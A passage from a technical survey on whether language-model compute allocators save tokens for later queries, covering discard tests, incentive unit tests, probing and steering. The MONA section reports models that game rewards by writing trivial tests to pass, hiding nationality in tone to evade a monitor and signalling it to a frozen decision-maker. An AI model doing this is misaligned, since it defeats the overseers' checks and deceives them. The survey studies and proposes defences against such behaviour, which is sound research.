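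Changing $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 0.7 moved the training score by only about one point. This makes sense because the objective doesn't penalize the tokens used in rewriting. Improving the document doesn't hurt performance on the current task, so there is no tradeoff between current and later tasks for $\gamma$ to control. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the discount applies across those attempts. A low value favours solving the task quickly, while a high value favours exploring early to improve later attempts.

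The model of Lu and colleagues would be a good positive control for the discard test because its training rewarded investment. An experimenter could tell the model that nobody will use the document, then count the tokens it generates while rewriting it. The surrounding software starts each rewriting phase, so the model can't skip the phase, but it could write less.

### A controller for streams of coding tasks

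*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an external controller for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, on which all these interventions are practical. The controller carries state from task to task within a software repository. This state includes "micro-skills" (one-line facts about the repository, such as which test command works), a record of which tools the agent has used, and the number of turns that earlier tasks took. Before each task, the controller adds proven micro-skills to the prompt, hides tools that look irrelevant, and sets a turn budget of 1.25 times the 90th percentile of turns among earlier successes. A run that exceeds this budget is checked more closely for unproductive loops but isn't stopped automatically.

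On 277 tasks from six repositories, the controller reduced average cost by 18.4% to 30.9%, depending on the agent and model. The success rate rose in four of five settings and fell by one percentage point in the fifth.

The controller clearly reads its state. The agent's behaviour without the controller suggests that swapping that state between repositories would remove much of the benefit. After at least five earlier tasks in a repository, 30% of the agent's tool calls repeated an action from one of them, while only 7% matched an action in a different repository's complete history.

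Falsified state shouldn't last long. The controller scores each micro-skill $f$ by

$$q_i(f) = \sum_{j<i} 0.8^{\,i-j}\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{task } j \text{ confirms } f] - 5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{task } j \text{ contradicts } f]\big)$$

and retires a confirmed one when its score drops below zero. A contradiction on the latest task contributes $-4$. Even an endless run of earlier confirmations adds up to at most $0.64/0.2 = 3.2$, so a false fact planted among the confirmed ones would disappear after the first task that contradicts it.

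The controller also invests in later tasks. A language model proposes new micro-skills after the fourth task and every five tasks after that. The cost of these calls is counted toward the task that just ended, although they can only help later ones. Every five tasks, the controller also restores the full set of tools, which raises that task's cost but can reveal that it was wrong to hide a tool. The controller initially cost more than it saved in five of the six repositories, but all six were cheaper by the sixth task. The early excess is weak evidence of investment because the first proposals come only after the fourth task and some of the controller's other calls serve the current task.

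By the discard test, the controller doesn't decide to make this investment. Its inputs are the current task and the accumulated state, neither of which includes how many tasks remain or what will happen to the state. It would make its proposals on schedule even if someone were about to delete the state. The streams for Matplotlib, xarray and Sphinx have 34, 39 and 44 tasks, so the published schedule puts a round of proposals after the last task of each, unless the software skips it.

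Li and colleagues state that no decision depends on a later task, although the design objective is the average cost over the whole stream. The paired experiments from the previous section would therefore find no anticipation effect in this system, even though it regularly uses tokens to benefit later tasks. Its designers made that tradeoff when they chose the schedule. They also applied the discard test by hand when they turned micro-skills off for security audits in which every task came from a new repository, because no later task could use them.

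### Present, revealed and pursued

Tests of this kind go back to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Its example is a news recommender that its developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easy to predict. When an algorithm changes the distribution of its own later inputs, the paper calls this auto-induced distributional shift.

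An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. Under a tight shared budget, an incentive to save tokens is present for every allocator. Training that rewards only the current query is meant to keep this incentive from being revealed. Even if it is revealed, an allocator may fail to pursue it because it can't forecast how many tokens later queries need. This failure was common in the planning experiments on language models.

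A negative result on a complex task is hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues designed "unit tests" so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed.

The first is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ with mean zero and variance $s\sigma^2$, and $y_2$ with mean zero and variance 1. The state $s$ is 0 or 1. The expected squared error, added over both predictions, is

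$$s\sigma^2 + \hat y_1^2 + 1 + \hat y_2^2,$$

so the best predictions for the current step are both zero. But if $\hat y_2$ exceeds 0.5, $s$ becomes 0 at the next step and $y_1$ becomes perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error and saves $\sigma^2$ on the next, so it pays in the long run whenever $\sigma^2 > 0.25$. A learner fails to the extent that it makes this worse prediction.

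The second test is the prisoner's dilemma from the LessWrong proposal in the previous section, in which the agent plays against its past self. The reward depends on the agent's current and previous actions.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −1/2. An agent should cooperate if it gives the next step's reward more than half the weight of the current one. Krueger and colleagues gave the next step's reward no weight, so their agent should defect.

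### How selection can reward cooperation

Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but when the population was large and $T$ was small, many failed by learning to cooperate or to make the worse prediction.

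The outer loop scored each learner by its performance on the last step of the interval. By then, a steady cooperator earns 0 because it benefits from its earlier cooperation, while a steady defector earns −1/2. Selection therefore favours the cooperator, although no learning step rewarded it for cooperating.

The effect appeared even at $T=1$, where selection is based on one step at a time. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five cooperators, one of which switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2, the highest reward, so the outer loop copies it over one of the cooperators. At the next step the original defector earns −1/2, because it also defected last time, while the new copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated. The outer loop then copies the new defector over the original one, and the three remaining cooperators survive.

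To separate the two mechanisms, they replaced the outer loop with an algorithm that maximizes the summed reward of the last $T$ steps. Cooperation then appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1, as expected if a longer horizon causes it.

Compute allocators also have outer loops, in which developers compare checkpoints, learning rates and prompts and keep those with the best benchmark results. If the benchmark is a stream of queries with one budget, this process can select for saving tokens even when every training update rewards only the current query. Choosing among five checkpoints is much weaker selection than repeatedly culling a population of 1,000. Still, explaining what shaped an allocator requires knowing how its developers chose it as well as what its reward was.

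### A false alarm from correlated actions

Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma even without an outer loop. It estimates the value of each action from experience. This version usually took the action with the higher estimate but explored at random 10% of the time. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future reward to zero, so the estimates were averages of immediate rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

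The agent can't observe the state, so it averages over whatever it did before. Let $p$ be the share of steps on which the previous action was the same as the current one. The estimates are then

$$Q(\text{defect}) = \tfrac12 - p, \qquad Q(\text{cooperate}) = p - 1.$$

If past and present actions are unrelated, $p$ is 0.5 and defecting looks better by 1/2. At $p = 0.75$ the two estimates are equal, and above that cooperation looks better. An agent that mostly repeats its favourite action can easily reach this point. When it switches to defecting, most defections soon follow other defections and earn −1/2, which makes cooperation look attractive again. (In practice $p$ differs between the two actions, but the effect is the same.)

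This is a false alarm if the question is whether the agent values later rewards, because the agent credits cooperation with a benefit that came from the previous cooperation. The failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the experimenters started the agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. When the failure occurred, it persisted for 50,000 steps.

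An allocator could mistakenly learn to be frugal if training rewards only the current answer and the allocator has no information about the remaining budget. After a run of low spending, more of the budget remains, so answers are better, and the learning algorithm may credit the improvement to low spending on the current query. Adding the remaining budget to the allocator's inputs helps to distinguish this mistake from an incentive to save for later queries. The learning algorithm can then compare high and low spending at the same remaining budget, which should remove frugality learned from the correlation but leave any incentive to save.

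### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates improves the state of a copy it is about to leave, so the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Under population-based training, this puts the cooperator at a disadvantage because it raises a rival's score. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

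In both unit tests, swapping reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with 10 learners and selection after every step. Swapping also eliminated the Q-learning failures, because a learner's own previous action no longer determined the state it encountered.

Swapping didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing a user an article increased their interest in that topic, and users whose interests matched what they saw visited more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 small networks to predict clicks and selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster and users' interests drifted further. The extra drift appeared only in networks with an accuracy above 60%.

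Swapping mainly made learning harder for networks without population-based training, and it had no clear effect on the drift in networks with it. This happened even though there were more learners than steps between selections, as swapping requires. Krueger and colleagues attribute the result to the copies growing apart. All of them start with the same users, but after a while the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

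For compute allocators, this suggests that context swapping works better for budgets than for notes. An allocator can leave its remaining 6,000 tokens to another stream, where they are about as useful. A memory file about one software project is mostly useless in another, so swapping files during training would probably hurt learning, as swapping did for the recommender. The streams' scores must also stay separate. If training adds them together, tokens that one stream saves and passes to another still raise the total, so the allocator again has an incentive to save.

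### Running the test on a language model

The prisoner's dilemma test was designed to evaluate learning algorithms, but a pretrained language model has already done most of its learning. The LessWrong proposal to run the test on such models therefore has to settle how to give the model its goal. If the goal is in the prompt, the result may depend heavily on the wording, so the proposal favors fine-tuning.

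Even after fine-tuning, a fairly capable model might recognize the game, because it is so simple and the paper describing it is probably in the training data. A model that was pursuing later rewards could then defect to pass the test. The proposal suggests more complex environments for this reason. A discard test inside ordinary work would be less conspicuous, since a notice that unused tokens expire looks like any other billing rule.

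Context swapping can also be done through the prompt, by telling the model that a different model will play the next round and benefit from its cooperation. If the model cooperates only when it will play the next round itself, simple generosity can't explain the cooperation. If it cooperates either way, the result is harder to interpret, because models learn from their training data that cooperation is admirable.

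### Removing the reward from later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, approached the same problem through training. Their concern is reward hacking over several steps, where an early action sets up a high reward later in a way that the developers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus the rewards that follow. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, trains the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ only on

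$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without observing what actually follows. The foresight in the system then comes from the overseer, and training gives the agent no reason to influence later states or rewards except in ways that the overseer approves of.

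The clearest experiment has two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes test cases for a programming problem, and an automated grader rewards tests that are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the problem well. The model then writes a program and earns a reward for passing its own tests. The test cases are the shared state, and the model can make the second reward easier to earn by writing tests that are easy to pass.

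With ordinary reinforcement learning, the tests became trivial, the measured reward rose, and the programs did badly on separate high-quality tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward counted towards the first step. The result held over ten random seeds, although the experimenters had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

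A second experiment adds an intervention on the state. The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalty but hid the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the original applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score didn't change.

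The protection disappears if approval depends on real outcomes. One variation computed approval by giving the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring the copy's decision. The model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. In a small grid world, training with a longer reward horizon also brought back a hack in which the agent blocks a camera to score twice.

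For a compute allocator, each query can be one step. The immediate reward is the score on that query, and the approval can be a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per token, the developers' estimate of a token's value to later queries. Together, these form the training objective of a fixed-price allocator. If the developers instead gave the leftover tokens to a frozen model and rewarded the allocator for that model's later scores, they would repeat the mistake from the loan experiment. Retuning $\lambda$ after every round to maximize the total score over a stream would also bring later results back into training, though only through that one number.

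MONA can also serve as a comparison condition. Developers could train one copy of an allocator on the summed score of each sequence and another on single queries with a penalty per token, then run the discard test on both. If only the copy trained on sequences uses more tokens when leftover tokens expire, training on sequences is the likely cause. If both do, the behaviour probably came from pretraining or from how the developers selected the models, since the MONA objective removes a reason to learn such plans but doesn't erase existing ones. Researchers have made a similar comparison at the level of single tokens using myopically trained transformers, in work that also looks for predictions of the future inside the network.

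## Probing for representations of future queries

The experiments so far measure how many tokens an allocator uses. If the weights are available, an experimenter can also look inside the network for information about later queries. A network holds a lot of information that doesn't affect what it does, so the experimenter also has to change what they found and check whether the current query gets a different number of tokens.

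### Probes and their controls

As a language model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. In the model Gemma-4-31B, each list has 5,376 entries. A probe is a simple predictor that learns to read some quantity from these numbers. A linear probe computes

$$\hat y = w^\top h + b,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat y$ is the predicted quantity. The experimenter runs the network on many examples, records $h$, fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the known values, and then tests the probe on new examples. The network itself doesn't change. Linear probes are popular because they can do very little calculation of their own. A more flexible predictor might work out the quantity from raw ingredients in $h$, and its success would then say more about the predictor than about the network.

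Even a linear probe can mislead, because its thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples and because the quantity it predicts may be easy to guess without the network. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) checked for both problems in *How Much is Left?*, where they trained probes to predict the length of a model's answers. The table gives average errors in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics problems.

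| Predictor | Total length, before the answer | Remaining length, during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess (the median) | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Surface features of the prompt | 50.5 | – |
| Probe with labels shuffled across answers | – | 66.5 |
| Probe with labels shuffled within each answer | – | 67.6 |
| Probe | 42.3 | 34.5 |

The shuffled-label control, which follows a 2019 proposal by Hewitt and Liang, trains an identical probe on lengths that belong to other activations. This probe did little better than a constant guess, so the real probe's accuracy depends on the true pairing of activations and lengths. The surface-feature baseline uses only the prompt's length and words. It achieved half of the real probe's improvement over the constant guess, so much of what the real probe seems to learn from the network is available from the prompt's text.

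A surface baseline can outperform a probe. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, had Gemma-4-31B choose between two paths through a small graph, then trained a probe to identify a state on the path the model had not chosen. The probe identified the state correctly in both graphs of a related pair 2.0% of the time. A baseline using a few features of the text and the model's choice did so 19.5% of the time. Sion had discarded an earlier target because it coincided with the lowest reward printed in the prompt in all 300 pilot graphs, so a predictor could have found it without representing any path.

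Sion later found that the probe couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so its earlier failure doesn't show that the model lacked the information. A null result from a probe needs a positive control, which is a quantity that the network certainly holds and that the same probe should find.

A probe that passes all these controls still shows only that the information is present. Sion cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that probes can accurately read properties that aren't needed for the model's task, and Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed information from the activations to test whether behaviour depended on it. In steering, the experimenter instead adds to the activations along the probe's direction and watches the output. This shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally uses the direction,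 since the addition may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

### Hidden, predictable and visible queries

What a probe for later queries can show depends on the information that the allocator has received.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the next query will be easy or hard, and the flip happens after the allocator has finished the current query. The activations are then independent of the outcome, and no probe can do better than 50% on new sequences except by luck. With 400 test sequences, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so about 95% of results should fall between 45% and 55%. If a probe reaches 65%, there is almost certainly a leak. For example, the serving software might have put the waiting queries into the same batch, or copies of one sequence might appear in both the training and the test data.

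This works only if each query's difficulty is drawn independently. If an experimenter shuffles four easy and four hard queries, the first query's difficulty helps predict the second's, because four of the seven queries left after a hard one are easy. A probe that reads only the current query's difficulty can therefore predict the next one's with 57% accuracy, without any leak.

An allocator could take future queries into account even if the probe performs at chance. *CoordRoute*'s router compares each request with the average value of later ones, and an allocator could do the same with a fixed average learned in training. That average would be the same in every sequence, so a probe would have no variation to detect.

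If the later query is hidden but predictable, decoding it above chance no longer implies a leak, because the probe may be decoding an expectation. Conversations are often predictable. *OnePred* (2026) studies how to forecast a user's next query from the preceding dialogue, which could let routing software prepare for it. The allocator's context contains the same dialogue, so the surface baseline should be a good text-based predictor. The activations are computed from that text, so they can't contain more information about the next query than the text does, but they can contain a forecast in a form that is easier to decode.

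A probe for a network's forecast of future queries may instead detect the cue behind the forecast. In the earlier design, neutral labels such as "set K" and "set M" indicate whether the remaining queries will need many tokens, so a probe that separates K from M might be detecting only the letter. The experimenter could use twenty labels, ten for each kind of sequence, then train the probe on twelve and test it on the other eight. If the probe classifies the held-out labels correctly, the network probably represents what they predict. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of held-out labels, since a thousand sequences with the same label amount to one observation.

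The choice between "a" and "an" is a clear example, on a much smaller scale, of an expectation that can be decoded. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained a linear map to predict the word after the article from the activations when the model chooses the article. In late layers, the map's agreement with the model's own top five predictions peaked at around 90%, far above the result for comparable random tokens. Predictions with no immediate use seem harder to find. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that its probes were clearly better than random only for the next token, although a different statistical method found dependence over longer distances.

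When the later query is visible in the prompt, information about it is easy to decode, because the network probably computes something like difficulty for any question it processes. The only informative experiment is to change the represented value and measure whether the compute allocated to the current query changes. As in the paired tests, point values suit this experiment better than difficulty.

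The experimenter would take many prompts in two versions that differ only in the later queries' points, record the activations as the model starts on the current query, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}.$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations should make the later queries seem more valuable to the model without changing the text. An allocator that saves tokens for those queries should then use fewer tokens on the current one. This decrease would help distinguish $v$ from a direction that merely represents a hard or important task, which would probably make the model think for longer.

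The reverse intervention sets every prompt to the average value along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{(h-\bar h)^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

If the current query normally gets 500 fewer tokens when valuable queries follow, but only 100 fewer after this edit, the direction accounts for most of the anticipation effect. The model can also attend to the later queries' tokens directly, so the experimenter may have to edit the activations there too. Three controls would help: a random vector of the same length as $v$, the same push on a prompt with only one query, and the same push after an announcement that unused tokens expire. If the effect comes from saving tokens for later queries, it should be absent in all three.

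As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have probed a compute allocator for representations of later queries and then altered them. The exams in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* are the right setting for this, but those experiments measured only behaviour. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed. Frontier models were consistently too optimistic, and stronger agents gave only somewhat better estimates (a correlation of about 0.35). An agent's stated estimate may also differ from whatever controls its spending. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had models write the user's next message, which tests whether they can anticipate it but not whether they allocate compute accordingly. Sion's framework includes an intervention on the represented future, but the experiments did not include it.

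### Forecasting the length of one answer

More is known about how models allocate compute within a single query. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any of it. On held-out problems, one probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual numbers. Correlations also exceeded 0.8 for the other models, and were generally higher in deeper layers.

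Sheng and colleagues then looked for a direction to steer along by subtracting the average activations on the easiest problems from the average on each of the four harder levels. The four vectors pointed almost the same way, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were longer for harder levels. The researchers averaged them and added a multiple of the result to the activations at every layer and token.

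On graduate-level science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model used 6,998 reasoning tokens without steering. Subtracting 0.2 times the vector reduced this to 1,022, and accuracy fell from 33.9% to 5.7%. Adding the same amount raised the count to 8,380 and accuracy to 40.3%. But in a 14-billion-parameter model, both interventions shortened the reasoning, from 6,366 tokens to 886 with the vector subtracted and 5,137 with it added.

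The vector acts partly through the marker that closes the reasoning, and subtracting the vector makes that marker more likely. Changing the marker's score directly was much cruder. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the score cut the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the marker's score is a result of planning rather than its cause. The comparison suggests that the vector changes more than one token's score, but that could happen without a plan. Because the researchers applied the vector at every token, the comparison also doesn't show that a length chosen in advance governs what follows.

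Merzouk and colleagues tracked the probe's length estimate as the model wrote its answer. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets, two of which only asked the model to count. On the five natural-language datasets, the probe's error before the answer was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of a constant guess. Some error is unavoidable because a model that samples its words gives answers of different lengths to the same prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on the grade-school problems, the probe's error was 1.22 to 1.41 times the spread in those lengths.

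During the answer, a probe can be fairly compared with a countdown that starts from the initial estimate and subtracts one at each token. A probe that reads the activations at every token had a lower error than the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and its error was more than one token lower than the countdown's in 13 of them. For Llama-3.1-8B on the grade-school problems, the probe's error was 36.6 tokens and the countdown's was 44.0, averaged over three training runs. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the errors were 123.6 and 123.3. The activations therefore often contain an updated estimate, but sometimes add nothing to the initial estimate.

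The updates are most striking when a model reconsiders. Across 55 occurrences of the word "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's answers, the predicted remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens, whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers. The rise could mean that the model represents the additional work ahead. Equally, the probe may have learned to predict a long remainder from the word "Wait" itself, which usually precedes one. Merzouk and colleagues did not match the comparison positions by word, so their test can't distinguish these explanations. In their illustrated example, the prediction rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained, so it moved in the right direction but was still much too low.

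They also steered Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction at one layer. Steering 8 units down multiplied the length of answers by 0.65 and cut the average from 227 tokens to 155, while steering 8 units up multiplied the length by 1.21 and raised the average to 283. They chose the layer and the range after looking at the results for three layers. At layer 8, steering 4 units towards longer answers shortened them, and at layer 16 the same change made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token limit. They didn't test a random direction, so it isn't clear how much of the effect is specific to length.

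### Plan, difficulty estimate or habit

Sheng and colleagues call their finding planning, while Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate. That caution seems right, because Sheng and colleagues built their vector from easy and hard problems. Adding it may make the model treat a question as harder, which would lengthen its reasoning even if the model had no representation of length. One could test this by asking a steered model to rate the difficulty of a question. If the ratings rise along with the token counts, the vector probably represents difficulty.

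An experimenter could also present the same problem twice, once with a high token price and once with a low one. The change in price should alter a plan for spending tokens but not an estimate of the problem's difficulty. Because the price is written in the prompt, the probe would again need a text baseline, followed by an intervention.

Comparing answers to the same question also controls for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for correctness. On questions built to test difficulty, a baseline using features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did, but the activations still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question. For length, the comparison has to use activations recorded while the model is answering. Before the first word, repeated runs of the same prompt have identical activations,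 so a probe can predict only a typical length.

Reasoning length can also depend on cues that have little to do with difficulty. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the first word of the reasoning in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that opens with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be long, and reasoning that opens with "To" or "First" tends to be short. They replaced only the first word of existing reasoning, kept the next 199 tokens fixed and let the model continue. On grade-school problems, changing an opening typical of long reasoning to "To" reduced the smallest model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. In a different selection of cases, changing an opening typical of short reasoning to "Okay" increased the remaining reasoning from 48 tokens to 510. The effect was weaker on programming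 problems, where openings typical of short reasoning cut the remaining length by only 5% to 13%.

The question and nearly all the visible work were the same in each comparison, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the change. Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two openings at each position. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total difference. Blocking attention from those positions to the opening word reduced the gap in output length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%.

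The opening word's effect on reasoning length looks more like a learned association than a decision about how much work the question needs. Certain openings probably went with long reasoning in training. Experimenters can use this effect to check a length probe. After they swap the opening word, the probe's reading should move with the new length if it tracks the amount of reasoning, and stay near the old value if it tracks difficulty.

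Even a real plan for the length of one answer would not be optimization across queries, and Re-FORC's forecasts are not either. These experiments provide methods, but they also show that a direction that predicts compute use, and changes it under steering, can have several origins.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons a network might carry information about the future. In pre-caching, training rewards the network for computing something at one token that is irrelevant there but will help later. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps at the current token, and later tokens happen to benefit. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the underlying tension between using activations to predict the next token and using the same activations as the record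 that later positions read.

The difference comes from the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction at position $j$. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but imagine a separate copy $\theta_i$ for each. A prediction can depend only on its own position and earlier ones, so the total loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_j).$$

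Setting all the copies equal to $\theta$ and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The first sum contains the diagonal terms, where $i = j$, which improve each prediction through the computation at its own position. The second sum contains the off-diagonal terms, which adjust the computation at position $i$ to reduce the loss at a later position $j$, and only these terms encourage pre-caching.

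Wu and colleagues remove them by blocking the gradient from each loss to the activations at earlier positions. Later positions can still read the earlier activations, but training no longer shapes those activations for their benefit. The result should be a myopic solution $\tilde\theta$, which satisfies

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

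In other words, given the past that these weights produce, no other weights would do better on the current predictions. The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest total loss that any myopic solution achieves and the lowest loss overall. A large gap means that good performance requires pre-caching. (The proof that this training reaches a myopic solution assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks lack, so measured gaps are estimates.)

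To confirm that transformers can learn to pre-cache, Wu and colleagues built a task that demands it. At each position the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

The network has to output its current input when the switch is off, and the sum of the sines of the ten previous inputs when the switch is on. A two-layer network can compute each sine in its first layer when the input arrives, then add the previous ten in its second layer. If it doesn't compute the sines until the switch is on, it has to compute all ten and their sum in one layer, which is much harder.

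With $p = 0.3$, ordinary training reached a normalized loss of 0.003, while myopic training reached only 1.03. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26. Even with $p = 0.01$, when a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, the loss was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training. Linear probes found the current sine in the first layer of the ordinary network. The probes could not have computed it from $x$, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear correlation.

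The results for language were different. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that later tokens mostly use breadcrumbs.

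A small gap could hide a large tradeoff, because the gap is the loss to later predictions minus the gain to current ones. To check for this, a second model was trained to predict each token as well as possible using the ordinary model's activations for the past. It scored 3.26, so the tradeoff worsened the ordinary model's current predictions by only about 0.02.

Across Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. Wu and colleagues started these runs from ordinary pretrained models rather than from scratch, so the gap may partly reflect how each size responds to a change in training. Their largest model is also far smaller than current frontier models, in which breadcrumbs may no longer dominate.

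A network can also represent information with no immediate use because of what Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call circuit sharing. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that it learns because it helps at one position also appears at positions where it doesn't help. They tested this on a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, where some squares have no bearing on the next move. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to the network's representation of those squares. Circuit sharing probably contributed more, since the 95% interval for its influence was 2.93 to 9.91, compared with 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching.

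Circuit sharing is a good reason to expect that a probe will find the difficulty of later queries in a prompt. The network learned to assess a question in order to answer it, and it applies the same weights to questions it is not yet answering. Breadcrumbs may explain some of the length signals. Just before the reasoning starts, the activations have to predict its first word, and reasoning that opens with "Okay" tends to differ in length from reasoning that opens with "First". A probe could therefore get some of its accuracy from information about the likely opening. Adding the probabilities of the common openings to the surface baseline would show how much of the accuracy comes from this.

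### A myopia gap between queries

The same comparison works for queries if each query takes the place of a token. The main change is that a thinking budget is a matter of sampled tokens, which reinforcement learning trains through rewards. Let $\tau_i$ be the text that the model writes for query $i$ and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid s_i)$ its probability given the shared state. The gradient of the summed score is

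$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{sum}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid s_i)\sum_{j\ge i} R_j\Big].$$

The off-diagonal terms, those with $j > i$, make a short answer to query 3 more likely if it tends to precede a good score on query 7. A developer could train one copy of an allocator with these terms and one without, then compare their total scores on new sequences with the same budget. The difference estimates the myopia gap between queries.

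The result depends on the per-token penalty applied to the myopic copy. In the earlier example with three queries and 10 units of computation, a myopic copy with no penalty behaves greedily, which produces a gap of 0.8 expected correct answers in the order A, B, C. A suitable constant penalty eliminates the gap. The developer should therefore tune the penalty before measuring. Any remaining gap then measures the value of responding to the budget or to later queries, beyond what a single penalty can achieve.

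The developer can also use the check for a hidden tradeoff here. Starting from the shared states left by the trained allocator, the developer trains a second copy to do as well as possible on the current query alone. In the example, that copy would use 8 units on A instead of 4 and gain 0.1. In a real system, such a gain would show that the trained allocator performs worse on current queries than it could. It wouldn't show that the allocator predicts anything, because a fixed-price allocator also gives A 4 units. To test for prediction, the developer still has to change the later queries, or their representation, and count tokens.

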